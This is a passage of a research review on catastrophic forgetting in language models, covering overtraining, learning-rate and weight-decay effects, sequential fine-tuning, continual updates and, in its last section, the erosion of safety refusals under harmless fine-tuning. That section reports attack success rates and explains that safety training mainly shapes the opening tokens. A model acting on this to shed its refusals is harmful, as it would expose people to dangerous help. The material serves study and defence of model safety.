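Springer and colleagues had already found that longer pretraining could make a larger model, OLMo-1B, perform worse after fine-tuning. The model's developers had published versions saved at many points during pretraining. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned these on the instruction dataset Anthropic-HH, choosing the best learning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, versions with more pretraining always performed better. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test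 of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of reasoning questions. Overall, it performed about as well as the fine-tuned version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

OLMo-1B's decline began after about 2.5 trillion tokens, and OLMo-7B showed none up to 3 trillion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that this is consistent with their extrapolated onsets of 1.8 trillion tokens for one billion parameters and 9 trillion for seven billion. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the Vietnamese test measures how fast a model learns, whereas much of the damage to OLMo-1B was forgetting during fine-tuning. When Springer and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, its score on the new task kept rising with more pretraining, but its results on some older benchmarks got worse.

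The OLMo-1B comparison is also confounded because all the versions came from a single run with a gradually falling learning rate, so those with more pretraining had also reached a lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues removed this difference in their own small models (15 to 90 million parameters, trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens) by lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They fine-tuned a 30-million-parameter model on six tasks, again choosing the best learning rate for each version. With enough pretraining, the fine-tuned model got worse at predicting web text in four of the six tasks, and in two it got worse at the new task itself. A lower learning rate during fine-tuning protected the old knowledge, but sometimes the model then learned the new task less well.

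A simplified network suggests why more training could make a model more fragile. It has two layers and no activation functions, and it learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Springer and colleagues added random noise of variance γ² to every weight and calculated how the noisy network's loss changes when pretraining adds the nth feature, of strength σ_n. In the idealised case the change is

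$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)\,\sigma_n,$$

where d is the width of the network. Learning the feature lowers the loss by σ_n², but it also gives the noise something new to disturb, which raises the loss by 2dγ²σ_n. If 2dγ² is 1, a feature of strength 3 lowers the loss by 6, while one of strength 0.5 raises it by 0.25. Without noise both features would help, so the base model keeps improving even after further pretraining has begun to harm the modified model.

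Other work partly supports this. *EvoLM* (2025) compared separate one-billion-parameter models pretrained on 20 to 320 billion tokens. Their gains after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning tailed off as pretraining grew, with signs of a possible decline. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that longer pretraining can also make OLMo less stable during fine-tuning on mathematics problems.

### The learning rate as an alternative explanation

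The number of tokens may matter less than the way developers end pretraining. They usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which improves the base model. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this step makes models fragile. Gradient descent with learning rate η is stable only where the loss has a curvature below about 2/η, so a lower rate allows the weights to settle in places where the loss curves more sharply. Fine-tuning then moves the weights by some amount Δ. As Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, the resulting rise in the pretraining loss is roughly

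$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta,$$

where H is the Hessian of that loss. The same movement therefore does twice as much damage if the curvature in its direction is twice as high.

Rofin and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining and fell at the end. They fine-tuned versions from different points in the run. Forgetting and their estimate of sharpness both jumped just when the learning rate began to fall. They acknowledge that this timing doesn't prove causation.

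Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate schedule directly in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Models pretrained at a constant rate had a higher pretraining loss, but after fine-tuning they beat the best model trained with a falling rate by an average of 0.3 points at one billion parameters and 1.1 at eight billion. The advantage at one billion parameters was 0.7 points after pretraining on 2 trillion tokens. These results show that the version with the lowest pretraining loss may not be the best one to fine-tune, but the differences are too small to settle how much of the OLMo-1B decline the schedule explains.

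A falling learning rate can't explain the Zyphra results, because those models trained at a constant rate after each warm-up. Rofin and colleagues may be studying a different problem. They describe heavily pretrained models as more plastic, meaning that fine-tuning changes their internal features too easily, while the Zyphra models became slower to learn. The small models in Springer and colleagues' work also grew more sensitive when pretrained on more tokens, even though the learning rate always ended at zero. However, longer runs spend more updates at low rates, so the learning-rate schedule could still be a cause.

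Developers can reduce the fragility during pretraining. Watts and colleagues used an optimizer that favors weights whose loss stays low when they are disturbed. They trained OLMo-2-1B normally on 4 trillion tokens, then used this optimizer for the last 50 billion, which reduced forgetting by 31% when the model later trained on mathematics. The method roughly doubles the computation for each update, so they applied it only near the end.

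The choice between standard optimizers also affects how well models adapt after long pretraining. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW, the usual version of Adam for language models, with Muon, a newer optimizer, in nearly 600 pretraining runs. Muon always achieved the lower pretraining loss, but with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models learned new tasks with less forgetting. On one mathematics dataset, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for models with 30 million parameters, but at only 10 for models with 600 million.

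Changing the fine-tuning method can also help. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) start fine-tuning OLMo-1B with a loss based mostly on pretraining text and gradually shift the emphasis to the new instructions. This reduced the harm linked to long pretraining, so some of that harm comes from the abrupt switch to a new objective. The method requires the earlier data, which people who download a finished model often don't have.

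### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay is a simpler remedy, because nearly every developer already uses it. After each gradient update, the AdamW optimizer shrinks every weight by a small fraction, equal to the learning rate times a setting λ that is usually 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.0004, each update shrinks the weights by 0.004%, and raising λ to 1 increases that to 0.04%. Weight decay has an effect similar to that of the L2 penalty that helped some of the image classifiers.

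In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to four billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay (λ) and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including reasoning, common sense and safety. Models pretrained with more weight decay than usual did better after fine-tuning. On the reasoning tasks, the best λ they tried was 1.0 for models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for a model pretrained on 140 tokens per parameter.

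In the second case, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss of the 140-token model from 2.6088 to 2.6208, and raising it to 1.0 increased the loss to 2.7064. Both models with stronger decay were still noticeably better after fine-tuning. A developer who chose λ by pretraining loss would have kept the default and ended up with a worse fine-tuned model. The advantage persisted when Han and colleagues varied the learning rates and other settings. They changed only the decay in their main comparisons, so the improvement must come from it.

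It is less clear why weight decay helps. With stronger decay, a simple linear classifier could read a text's topic or sentiment more accurately from the model's internal features, which may give fine-tuning a better starting point. The models also overfitted their pretraining data less. Stronger decay lowered the rank of some attention weight matrices as well, roughly halving it at λ = 1. In the image classifiers, the rank that fell was that of a layer's features, not its weights. Han and colleagues stress that these links are correlations.

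Han and colleagues measure plasticity by the score after fine-tuning, which depends on what a model already knows as well as on how readily it learns. Some of the more adaptable models also lost more of their earlier abilities. Each model went through one round of fine-tuning, so the experiments don't show whether stronger weight decay would delay a decline over many rounds. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest stronger decay as a way to limit weight growth, but they used λ = 0.1 in all their runs, and weight size didn't track the decline in those runs. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the best value of λ was lower for the model with more pretraining. Even that model had seen only 210 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the amount at which OLMo-1B began to fine-tune worse. Han and colleagues caution that for very large or heavily pretrained models, the lower pretraining loss that comes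 with weaker decay may matter more than the added plasticity from stronger decay.

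## Skills and knowledge lost over sequences of tasks and web crawls

How much a model forgets depends more on what the training rounds contain than on how many there are. Some chat models lost nearly all their skill at school mathematics after eight small fine-tuning tasks, while other models kept their general abilities through 113 monthly updates on web text.

### Eight tasks in a row

In *TRACE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned five chat models with 7 or 13 billion parameters: two versions of Llama 2, two of Vicuna and one of Baichuan 2. They trained each model on eight tasks in turn, with 5,000 examples per task. The tasks were identifying the stance of Chinese social media posts, judging whether US central bank statements favoured tighter or looser policy, summarising council meetings, completing Python code, answering school science questions, solving two kinds of arithmetic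 problem and simplifying German news.

By the end of the sequence, all five models scored below 5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama-2-13B fell from 43.1% to 2.1% according to the paper's results table, though the abstract gives its starting score as 28.8%. Knowledge declined less consistently. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, Llama-2-13B fell from 54.6% to 41.9%, while Llama-2-7B barely changed. All five models improved on reading questions in several languages, perhaps because of the Chinese and German tasks. Instruction following got worse. When GPT-4 compared answers from before and after the sequence, it rated the fine-tuned model's answer better in 12% of cases and the original's better in 58%.

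Wang and colleagues also tested the two Llama models' reasoning after each task. It improved after the science questions and declined after the others, including the arithmetic. The science answers came with explanations, but the arithmetic answers were just numbers. Training on such answers may teach a model to stop working through problems step by step, which would explain much of the collapse on GSM8K. Llama-2-7B scored 12.7 points higher on GSM8K when GPT-4 had written out the reasoning behind each training answer than after the ordinary sequence. But it had trained on only 500 examples per task, so part of the improvement may come from training less.

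The central bank task shows that a single measurement can mislead. The table gives each model's accuracy on this task, in per cent, after training on it and after each later task.

| Model | Central bank | Meetings | Python | Science | Arithmetic 1 | Arithmetic 2 | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 73.5 | 67.0 | 65.8 | 0 | 59.5 | 57.7 | 60.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 75.4 | 73.8 | 74.8 | 3.0 | 72.1 | 71.0 | 71.7 |
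| Vicuna-7B | 73.8 | 73.2 | 74.4 | 0 | 60.5 | 56.7 | 67.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 74.1 | 73.9 | 73.1 | 0 | 75.4 | 67.8 | 71.4 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 68.1 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 2.0 | 36.3 | 34.7 | 33.5 |

After training on the science task, the models got almost every answer on the central bank task wrong. Guessing among the few categories would have scored far better, so the models had probably stopped answering in the expected form. One round of arithmetic training then restored most of the skill, without any central bank examples. When Wang and colleagues put the science task last for Llama-2-7B, the model's average score over all eight tasks was 32.9%, compared with 48.7% in the original order. Most of that gap comes from the central bank task and the Chinese posts, on which the model scored zero. Both scores might have recovered if the sequence had continued.

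Replay, which mixed a tenth of the earlier data into each round, left Llama-2-7B slightly better on the eight old tasks than when it had just learned them. Its GSM8K score still fell to 3.0%, probably because the stored examples contained little step-by-step mathematics. With LoRA adapters, the model scored 14.7% on GSM8K, compared with 3.5% after full fine-tuning, but it averaged only 12.7% on the eight tasks.

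### Five writing tasks and where the losses fell

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained several models on five writing tasks in a fixed order: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions, giving explanations and writing headlines. They tested the models' general abilities after each task. The scores of BLOOMZ-7.1B, a multilingual model already trained to follow instructions, fell from 33.1% to 25.6% on MMLU, from 59.2% to 49.2% on reasoning and from 48.8% to 33.1% on reading comprehension.

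The larger BLOOMZ models lost more accuracy on MMLU because they started with higher scores and all the models ended near 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. The larger losses are therefore weaker evidence that forgetting increases with model size.

Luo and colleagues also report the average relative loss over the five steps, which indicates when the losses occurred. If each task had caused the same loss, this average would be 60% of the final loss. For LLaMA-7B on MMLU, the average and final losses are almost equal, at 34.6% and 35.5%, so nearly all the damage must have occurred during the first task. For BLOOMZ-7.1B they are about 18% and 23%, which also suggests larger losses early on. This is saturation, but for LLaMA the explanation is trivial because a model already reduced to guessing has no more knowledge to lose on this test.

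Luo and colleagues also compared LLaMA-7B with Alpaca-7B, the same model after a round of general instruction training. Both were then trained on the five tasks, so the comparison is close to a test for compounding. Alpaca lost 9.4 points on MMLU and LLaMA lost 13.2. On reasoning, Alpaca lost 6.4 points and LLaMA lost 18.4. The earlier round made the later ones less harmful, perhaps because Alpaca had already learned the instruction format, which LLaMA had to learn during the first task. In the multilingual pair, BLOOMZ lost more than BLOOM, but it also started with higher scores.

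The problem persists in newer, better base models, as Padmanabhan and colleagues showed with Qwen2.5. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) repeated the eight-task sequence with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. Accuracy on old tasks again dropped sharply, sometimes to zero, and rebounded during later tasks.

### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

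Zheng and colleagues call such a drop spurious forgetting. They argue that a model needs both the relevant knowledge and what they call task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge in the form a task requires. Training on a new task can destroy task alignment while leaving the knowledge almost intact.

To separate the two, they trained a new model on invented biographies, so they knew exactly which facts it had seen. The model first read statements about 100,000 people, giving each one's birthday, birthplace, university, subject, employer and workplace. It then learned to answer questions about these people (task 0), and after that about 20,000 new people (task 1). Within 150 updates on task 1, accuracy on task 0 fell from nearly 100% to around 10%.

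For the recovery test, the researchers took a copy of the model at each stage, trained it for one pass on the questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. The retraining data did not contain the tested facts, so the copy could answer correctly only if it still stored them. After those 150 updates, recovered accuracy was still nearly 100%, and at the end of task 1 it was 96%. Retraining also restored refusals in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which lost them after training on ten examples and regained them after training on ten others.

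Zheng and colleagues found that the first updates on task 1 mostly reversed what the model had learned for task 0, and that later updates changed the lowest layers in new directions. They explain why this could leave knowledge intact with a simplified layer that turns inputs X into features WX. Suppose an update ΔW satisfies WᵀΔW = 0. Then

$$(WX)^\top(\Delta W X)=X^\top W^\top\Delta W X=0,$$

so the features shift at right angles to the old ones, which remain present underneath. The later layers may still misread the shifted features. The argument assumes linear layers and small weights, so it makes the explanation plausible without proving it for a real transformer.

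Freezing the lowest layers raised the biography model's final accuracy on task 0 from 11% to 44%, and the model still learned task 1. Replay worked much better, giving 77% with a fifth of the old data and 81% with half. On the eight-task sequence, freezing three layers raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score from 47.4% to 53.2%. However, on ten rounds of new facts in an unfamiliar format, freezing three layers from the start was worse than ordinary training, because the model needed to change those layers to learn.

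The recovery test is limited evidence. It used questions about 50,000 people, far more old data than many developers have. The main experiment added only one new task, yet 4% of the answers became unrecoverable. If each of many rounds erased that much, the real losses would matter, even though most of each sudden drop was spurious.

### A shared shift and a slow erosion

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that the two kinds of loss can occur at different speeds in the same round. They trained a transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B. Answers about group A came from one half of a list, such as a list of cities, and answers about group B came from the other half. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's half. Recall of group A collapsed, partly returned while the model was still training on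 the new people, and then slowly declined. The model was never trained on group A again, so the facts that returned must have survived the collapse.

A simplified memory shows how this can happen. The model represents the question in fact i by a key

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

where μ is common to all the questions, e_i is specific to one fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. When the model learns a new fact, the update also moves every other fact's internal state in proportion to the overlap of their keys, which is about α. At first the model spreads its predictions over both halves of the list, while every new answer lies in group B's half. All the errors therefore push in the same direction, and every state moves that way together. Group A's facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the output now favours the wrong half of the list.

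Learning the individual facts takes longer. With n new facts, the error common to all of them affects each state with weight α, while a fact's own error has weight 1/n. If α is 0.5 and n is 1,000, the common error's effect is 500 times as strong. The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard operation that rescales each internal state to a fixed length. As the common shift grows, normalisation shrinks the part of the state that identifies each fact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them, so training reverses it and group A's facts become readable again. However, changes specific to each old fact continue to build up and cause the later erosion.

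Palit and colleagues tested this explanation by subtracting the average change in the outputs for group A's questions. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. In a second experiment, they trained OLMo 2 1B on invented people and tracked real facts it already knew. Recall of those facts collapsed, recovered and then slowly declined, as before. When they trained the model on real products and their makers instead, recall never recovered. A product's type helps predict its maker, so the common shift stayed useful and training did not reverse it. Removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Much of the loss that looked permanent was therefore a loss of access, although the edit also lowered recall of the new facts. These results come from one small pretrained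 model, and the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

Other damage is harder to undo after training. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports that forgetting is concentrated in the output embeddings (the weights that produce each token's score) of tokens that are rare in the new text. The Adam optimizer can move these weights a long way even when their gradients are tiny, because its step is roughly

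$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where η is the learning rate, m the average gradient, v the average squared gradient and ε a small constant. With a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ and an ε of 10⁻⁸, the step is 99% of the learning rate. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ cuts it to 1%. Using a larger ε for the output layer alone removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. Training was unstable in the eighth. Editing the altered embeddings afterwards recovered less than 5%. That doesn't prove the knowledge was gone, since retraining might still have revived it, but it does show that knowing where the damage lies may not be enough to repair it.

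### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct results, without a KL penalty. They ran dozens of versions with different settings and compared models that did equally well on the new task. As supervised fine-tuning improved the new skill, it increasingly weakened older ones, such as general knowledge, instruction following and coding. Reinforcement learning left the older skills almost unchanged.

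The proposed explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning finds one close to what the model already does. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in style A 30% of the time, correctly in style B 10% of the time, and wrongly 60% of the time. If training rewards any correct answer and preserves the relative frequencies of A and B, the model will use A 75% of the time and B 25%. The KL divergence of this new policy from the old one is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. If the supervised examples all use style B, a model that copies them perfectly has a divergence of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Both trained models always answer correctly, but the second has moved much further from the original.

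Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the policy closest in KL to the starting model among those that always answer correctly. The proof averages KL over the new policy's answers, as in the example. In the experiments, KL averaged over the old model's answers predicted forgetting best, though both versions predicted it well in the toy image classifier. Changes in the weights were much poorer predictors.

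They also tested whether forgetting depended more on KL than on the choice of algorithm. In the toy task, the classifier could label an image of a digit with any digit that was also odd or also even, so the researchers could calculate which correct labels would change the classifier least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting.

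Lai and colleagues instead argue that reinforcement learning preserves old skills because it penalizes wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions to separate this effect from that of learning from the model's own samples. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as full reinforcement learning. A method that used both good and bad examples from outside sources caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the source of the answers matters more than the penalty for wrong ones, at least on that task.

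The wider claim that KL determines forgetting is less certain, because *Retaining by Doing* found a weaker link between them. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet explain why moving further on a new task should disrupt old knowledge. Palit and colleagues' common shift is one possible mechanism, though their experiments didn't include reinforcement learning. Each language model in the comparison learned only one task, so the advantage might shrink or grow over many rounds.

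### Learning from a frozen copy

A model can also be trained to match an earlier version of itself, which is called self-distillation. The self-generated replay in *Forgetting in Language Models* can work this way, with a KL penalty for departing from the old model's predictions on the generated text. The penalty then applies to samples of what the model had already learned as well as to the new task. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting but made training much slower, whereas the self-generated text allowed fast training with little forgetting. The method worked less well in a model pretrained close to the limit of what it could store, because learning more Spanish then meant losing some of what it had learned before.

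The quality of the generated text also matters. Zheng and colleagues tried an older form of self-generated replay on their biographies, in which the model wrote question-and-answer pairs and trained on them as if they were real. Fewer than 20% of the pairs passed basic checks, and nearly half contained invented content. Accuracy on the old task reached only 19%. If this process were repeated, each version of the model could pass its errors on to the next.

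### More than a hundred monthly updates

All these rounds introduced a narrow task or a set of unfamiliar facts. Updating a model with recent web pages is a gentler change, even over many more rounds. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) used 114 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, taken between May 2013 and July 2024. They pretrained a three-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then updated it on each of the other 113 snapshots in order. In the longer runs, each update used about 2.9 billion tokens.

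The simplest schedule warmed up the learning rate at the start of every month and then lowered it along a cosine curve,

$$\eta(t)=\tfrac12\,\eta_{\max}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right),$$

where t is the number of updates since the warm-up and T the number by the end of the month. The best peak, η_max, was 0.0001, one thirtieth of the peak in the initial pretraining. Higher peaks made every measure worse. Lower ones protected old material but reduced learning from the new month. A second schedule also lowered the peak from month to month, following one long cosine curve over the whole series. Two other methods, one with a slower decline in the learning rate and one that averages the weights, had effects between these two on older months.

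Li and colleagues compared two replay mixtures. The first used half of each update's tokens for the current month and split the rest equally among all earlier months. The second gave every month an equal share, so by the last update the newest month received less than 1% of the tokens.

The table shows how well the models predicted held-out web pages. Each figure is a model's loss minus that of a model trained from scratch on all 114 months, averaged over the series, so lower is better. A difference of 0.082 means the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, is about 8.5% higher.

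| Training method | Older months | Current month |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly cosine, no replay | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Falling monthly peaks, no replay | 0.058 | −0.002 |
| Half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half replay and falling peaks | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Equal share for every month | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Retraining from scratch every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 |

Without replay, the models learned each new month best but forgot the most. Lowering the peak learning rate from one month to the next reduced the forgetting, and replaying older data removed nearly all of it. The updated models did well when they combined the lower peaks with training data that was half replay. On old pages, they nearly matched models retrained from scratch. They did better on current pages, partly because the retrained models were up to two years out of date when tested.

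This approach used 440 billion tokens, while the seven retrained models used a total of 1.16 trillion, or 2.6 times as many. But the comparison favors updating in one respect, because the last retrained model had seen only 220 billion tokens, half as many as the last updated model. When Li and colleagues limited the updated model to 220 billion tokens as well, its loss on older months was 0.025 above the reference. Updating still required much less training, and it provides a new model every month.

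Penalizing the model for departing from the previous month's outputs had no measurable effect on forgetting in the longer runs. Such a penalty limits only the change within each round, though a stronger one might have done more. Another method, which slowed changes to weights that mattered for earlier months, reduced the loss on older pages to 0.055 but made the model worse at learning new ones.

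General abilities did not decline, even when updates without replay made the model worse at predicting old web pages. The initial model averaged 48.5 on 22 standard tests. After 113 monthly updates, it averaged 49.6 without replay and 50.1 with half replay. The model trained from scratch on all the months averaged 50.6. Without replay, the model also retained facts that stayed the same on Wikipedia fairly well, and scores for a given month sometimes peaked years after the model had trained on that month's pages.

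Replay can hurt where the old material is out of date. It improved predictions of mathematics answers and of the documentation for NumPy, a long-established programming library, but worsened predictions for Stack Overflow, a programming forum, and for PyTorch, a newer library. Much of the replayed text dates from before PyTorch existed. Forgetting an old crawl can therefore include losing information that a current model no longer needs.

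### Why successive crawls do less harm

Web crawls repeat much of the content of earlier crawls, so a new round of training often includes some replay by accident. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) report that only 30–40% of the web addresses in a crawl had never appeared in an earlier one. They trained six open models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families for one more round, using educational pages from after each model's original cutoff. Every model's average score on 13 standard tests stayed within one percentage point of its starting value. Five of the six also improved on questions about news from before the cutoff, which the researchers attribute mainly to the repeated pages.

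Format also matters, because another month of web pages still trains the model to continue ordinary text, whereas the science task in Wang and colleagues' sequence changed how the models answered. The monthly updates also used a low learning rate and left out instruction training, so they do not show that a chat model would keep its post-training skills. Öncel and colleagues added instruction training to two of their updated models. Both kept the new knowledge after supervised fine-tuning, but DPO then removed part of the gain in Llama-3.1-8B and increased it in OLMo2-7B.

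Average accuracy can also hide many changes in individual answers. On true-or-false questions about earlier news, OLMo2-7B's accuracy rose by 16.7 points after its update. It corrected its answers to 26.0% of the questions but got another 9.3% wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was almost flat, with 8.2% of answers corrected and 8.5% newly wrong. Some of these reversals must be guesses that happened to change, since guessing gets half of true-or-false questions right. To find real losses, a developer would need to ask about the same facts in several ways, before and after each update.

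## Safety behaviour over successive fine-tuning tasks

Chat models learn late in training to refuse dangerous requests, and this skill, like school mathematics or instruction following, can weaken with further training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can make a chat model comply with requests it used to refuse. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Alssum, Itani and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples of safe behaviour and then fine-tuned copies of it on three harmless tasks. The attack success rate afterwards was 66.0% for the copy trained on school mathematics, 46.4% for Python code and 6.2% for labelling film reviews as positive or negative. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports attack success rates above 52% after fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, even when the researchers picked the ones they expected to do the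 least damage.

Qi, Panda and colleagues later proposed that safety is fragile because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. As Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, summarise the idea, models learn to begin with a refusal phrase, and their deeper behaviour changes little. This matters because each token depends on the ones before it, and the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is a product:

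$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_t P(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

A model that begins its answer with an apology nearly always goes on to refuse, while one that begins with "Here are the steps" tends to continue as it would have without safety training. Fine-tuning can therefore undo safety behaviour by changing only the opening of the answer.

Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time and otherwise complies. If a round of training multiplies the odds of a compliant opening by ten, attack success rises from 1% to about 9%. A second such round raises it to about 50%, and a third to about 91%. The second round adds five times as many percentage points as the first. The growth in attack success can therefore speed up from a low start, or slow down from a high one, even if every round has the same effect on the odds.

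### Three tasks in every order

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested whether such losses build up over several rounds. They took three tasks from Wang and colleagues' sequence (Python code, German news and science questions) and trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models on them in all six orders. For each task, they trained a new LoRA adapter for three passes over 5,000 examples, then merged it into the model's weights. After each merge, they gave the model 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, and a second model judged the answers.

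At the start, Mistral complied with 52.1% of the requests and Llama with 5.8%. Every order left both models less safe, with average rates of 68.7% for Mistral and 33.5% for Llama after three rounds. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order. The rate for a third model, Gemma-2-9B, rose less, from 2.1% to an average of 8.5%.

Over-refusal also fell, so the models had become more compliant in general. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, Mistral's refusal rate fell from 13.0% to 4.0% and Llama's from 72.4% to 12.3%.

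Averaging the published attack success rates by round shows when the damage occurred.

| Model | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 64.3% | 70.8% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 23.2% | 29.7% | 33.5% |

On average, the erosion levels off over the three rounds, and on Mistral it partly reverses. On Llama, the rounds added 17.4, 6.6 and 3.8 points to the rate. On Mistral, the first two added 12.2 and 6.5 points, and the third lowered the rate by 2.1. Each task appears equally often in each position, so the slowdown can't come from harsher tasks coming first.

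Safety can degrade even without switching between tasks. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also divided 5,000 code examples into three rounds, which raised attack success by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama. A single round on 5,000 code examples, with the same total number of updates, had raised it by 7.1 points on Mistral and 24.6 on Llama. Splitting the training made little difference to Llama but may have made it more harmful to Mistral, perhaps because the learning rate returns to its peak at the start of every round. Each kind of training was run only once, so this is weak evidence at most.

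### A task that does more damage later

The averages hide large differences between the tasks. The next table, also calculated from the published results, gives the average percentage-point change in attack success for each task when it came first, second or third.

| Task | Llama: first | Second | Third | Mistral: first | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | +24.6 | +6.7 | −8.3 | +7.1 | −2.5 | −11.9 |
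| German news | +22.9 | +5.8 | +2.5 | +16.2 | +10.4 | −0.6 |
| Science questions | +4.6 | +7.1 | +17.3 | +13.3 | +11.7 | +6.0 |

On Llama, the science questions are an exception to the trend. Training on them added 4.6 points to the original model's rate, but 12.9 points after code and then German news, and 21.7 points after German news and then code. This comparison is the test for compounding described earlier. A developer who had tried the science data only on a fresh copy of Llama would have badly underestimated its effect at the end of the sequence.

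Drift can saturate on average and still compound for one task because the average combines opposite trends. In the third round on Llama, the science questions added 17.3 points, German news added 2.5 and code subtracted 8.3, which gives the round's average of 3.8. Code and German news did most of their damage when they came first.

The evidence for compounding is weaker than the percentage-point changes suggest, because Llama started with such a low rate of harmful answers. Training on the science questions multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by about 1.9 when they came first, and by 1.7 in one order and 2.5 in the other when they came last. Measured in odds, only the second of these orders shows compounding, and the higher starting rate alone can explain the larger percentage-point rise in the first. The saturation is more robust, since training on code multiplied Llama's odds by about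 7 when it came first and lowered them in both orders where it came last.

Mistral shows no compounding from the science questions, which added 13.3 points when they came first and 3.7 and 8.4 when they came last. Most of these sequences also ran only once. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one order with three random seeds, Llama's final rate varied with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. That is small compared with the gap between 4.6 and 21.7 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the result on Llama. But the compounding appeared in one task on one model, and more clearly on one scale than another, which is far too little evidence for a general law.

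It is also unclear why code lowered the rate when it came last. The models may have started refusing again, or they may have answered harmful requests with text too poor or irrelevant for the judge to label harmful. Both would count as safe, but only refusing again would mean the models had recovered their safety training.

### Replaying safe answers or copying the original model

Mixing safety examples into every round prevents most of the erosion, but the result depends on what the model learns from them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado stored 500 prompts and added them to the 5,000 examples of each task. Of these, 350 were harmful requests paired with refusals, and 150 were harmless requests that looked suspicious, paired with helpful answers. The training loss was

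$$L=L_{\text{task}}+s\,L_{\text{answers}}+m\,L_{\text{logits}},$$

where s and m are each 0 or 1. L_answers is the usual fine-tuning loss on the stored answers. L_logits is the average squared difference between the logits of the model in training and those of the original model on the same stored text. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into token probabilities, so this term teaches it to make the original model's predictions, whatever they were.

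The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) and over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard at the end of training, averaged over three of the six orders.

| Training | Mistral: ASR | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: ASR | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With safe answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
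| With logit matching | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

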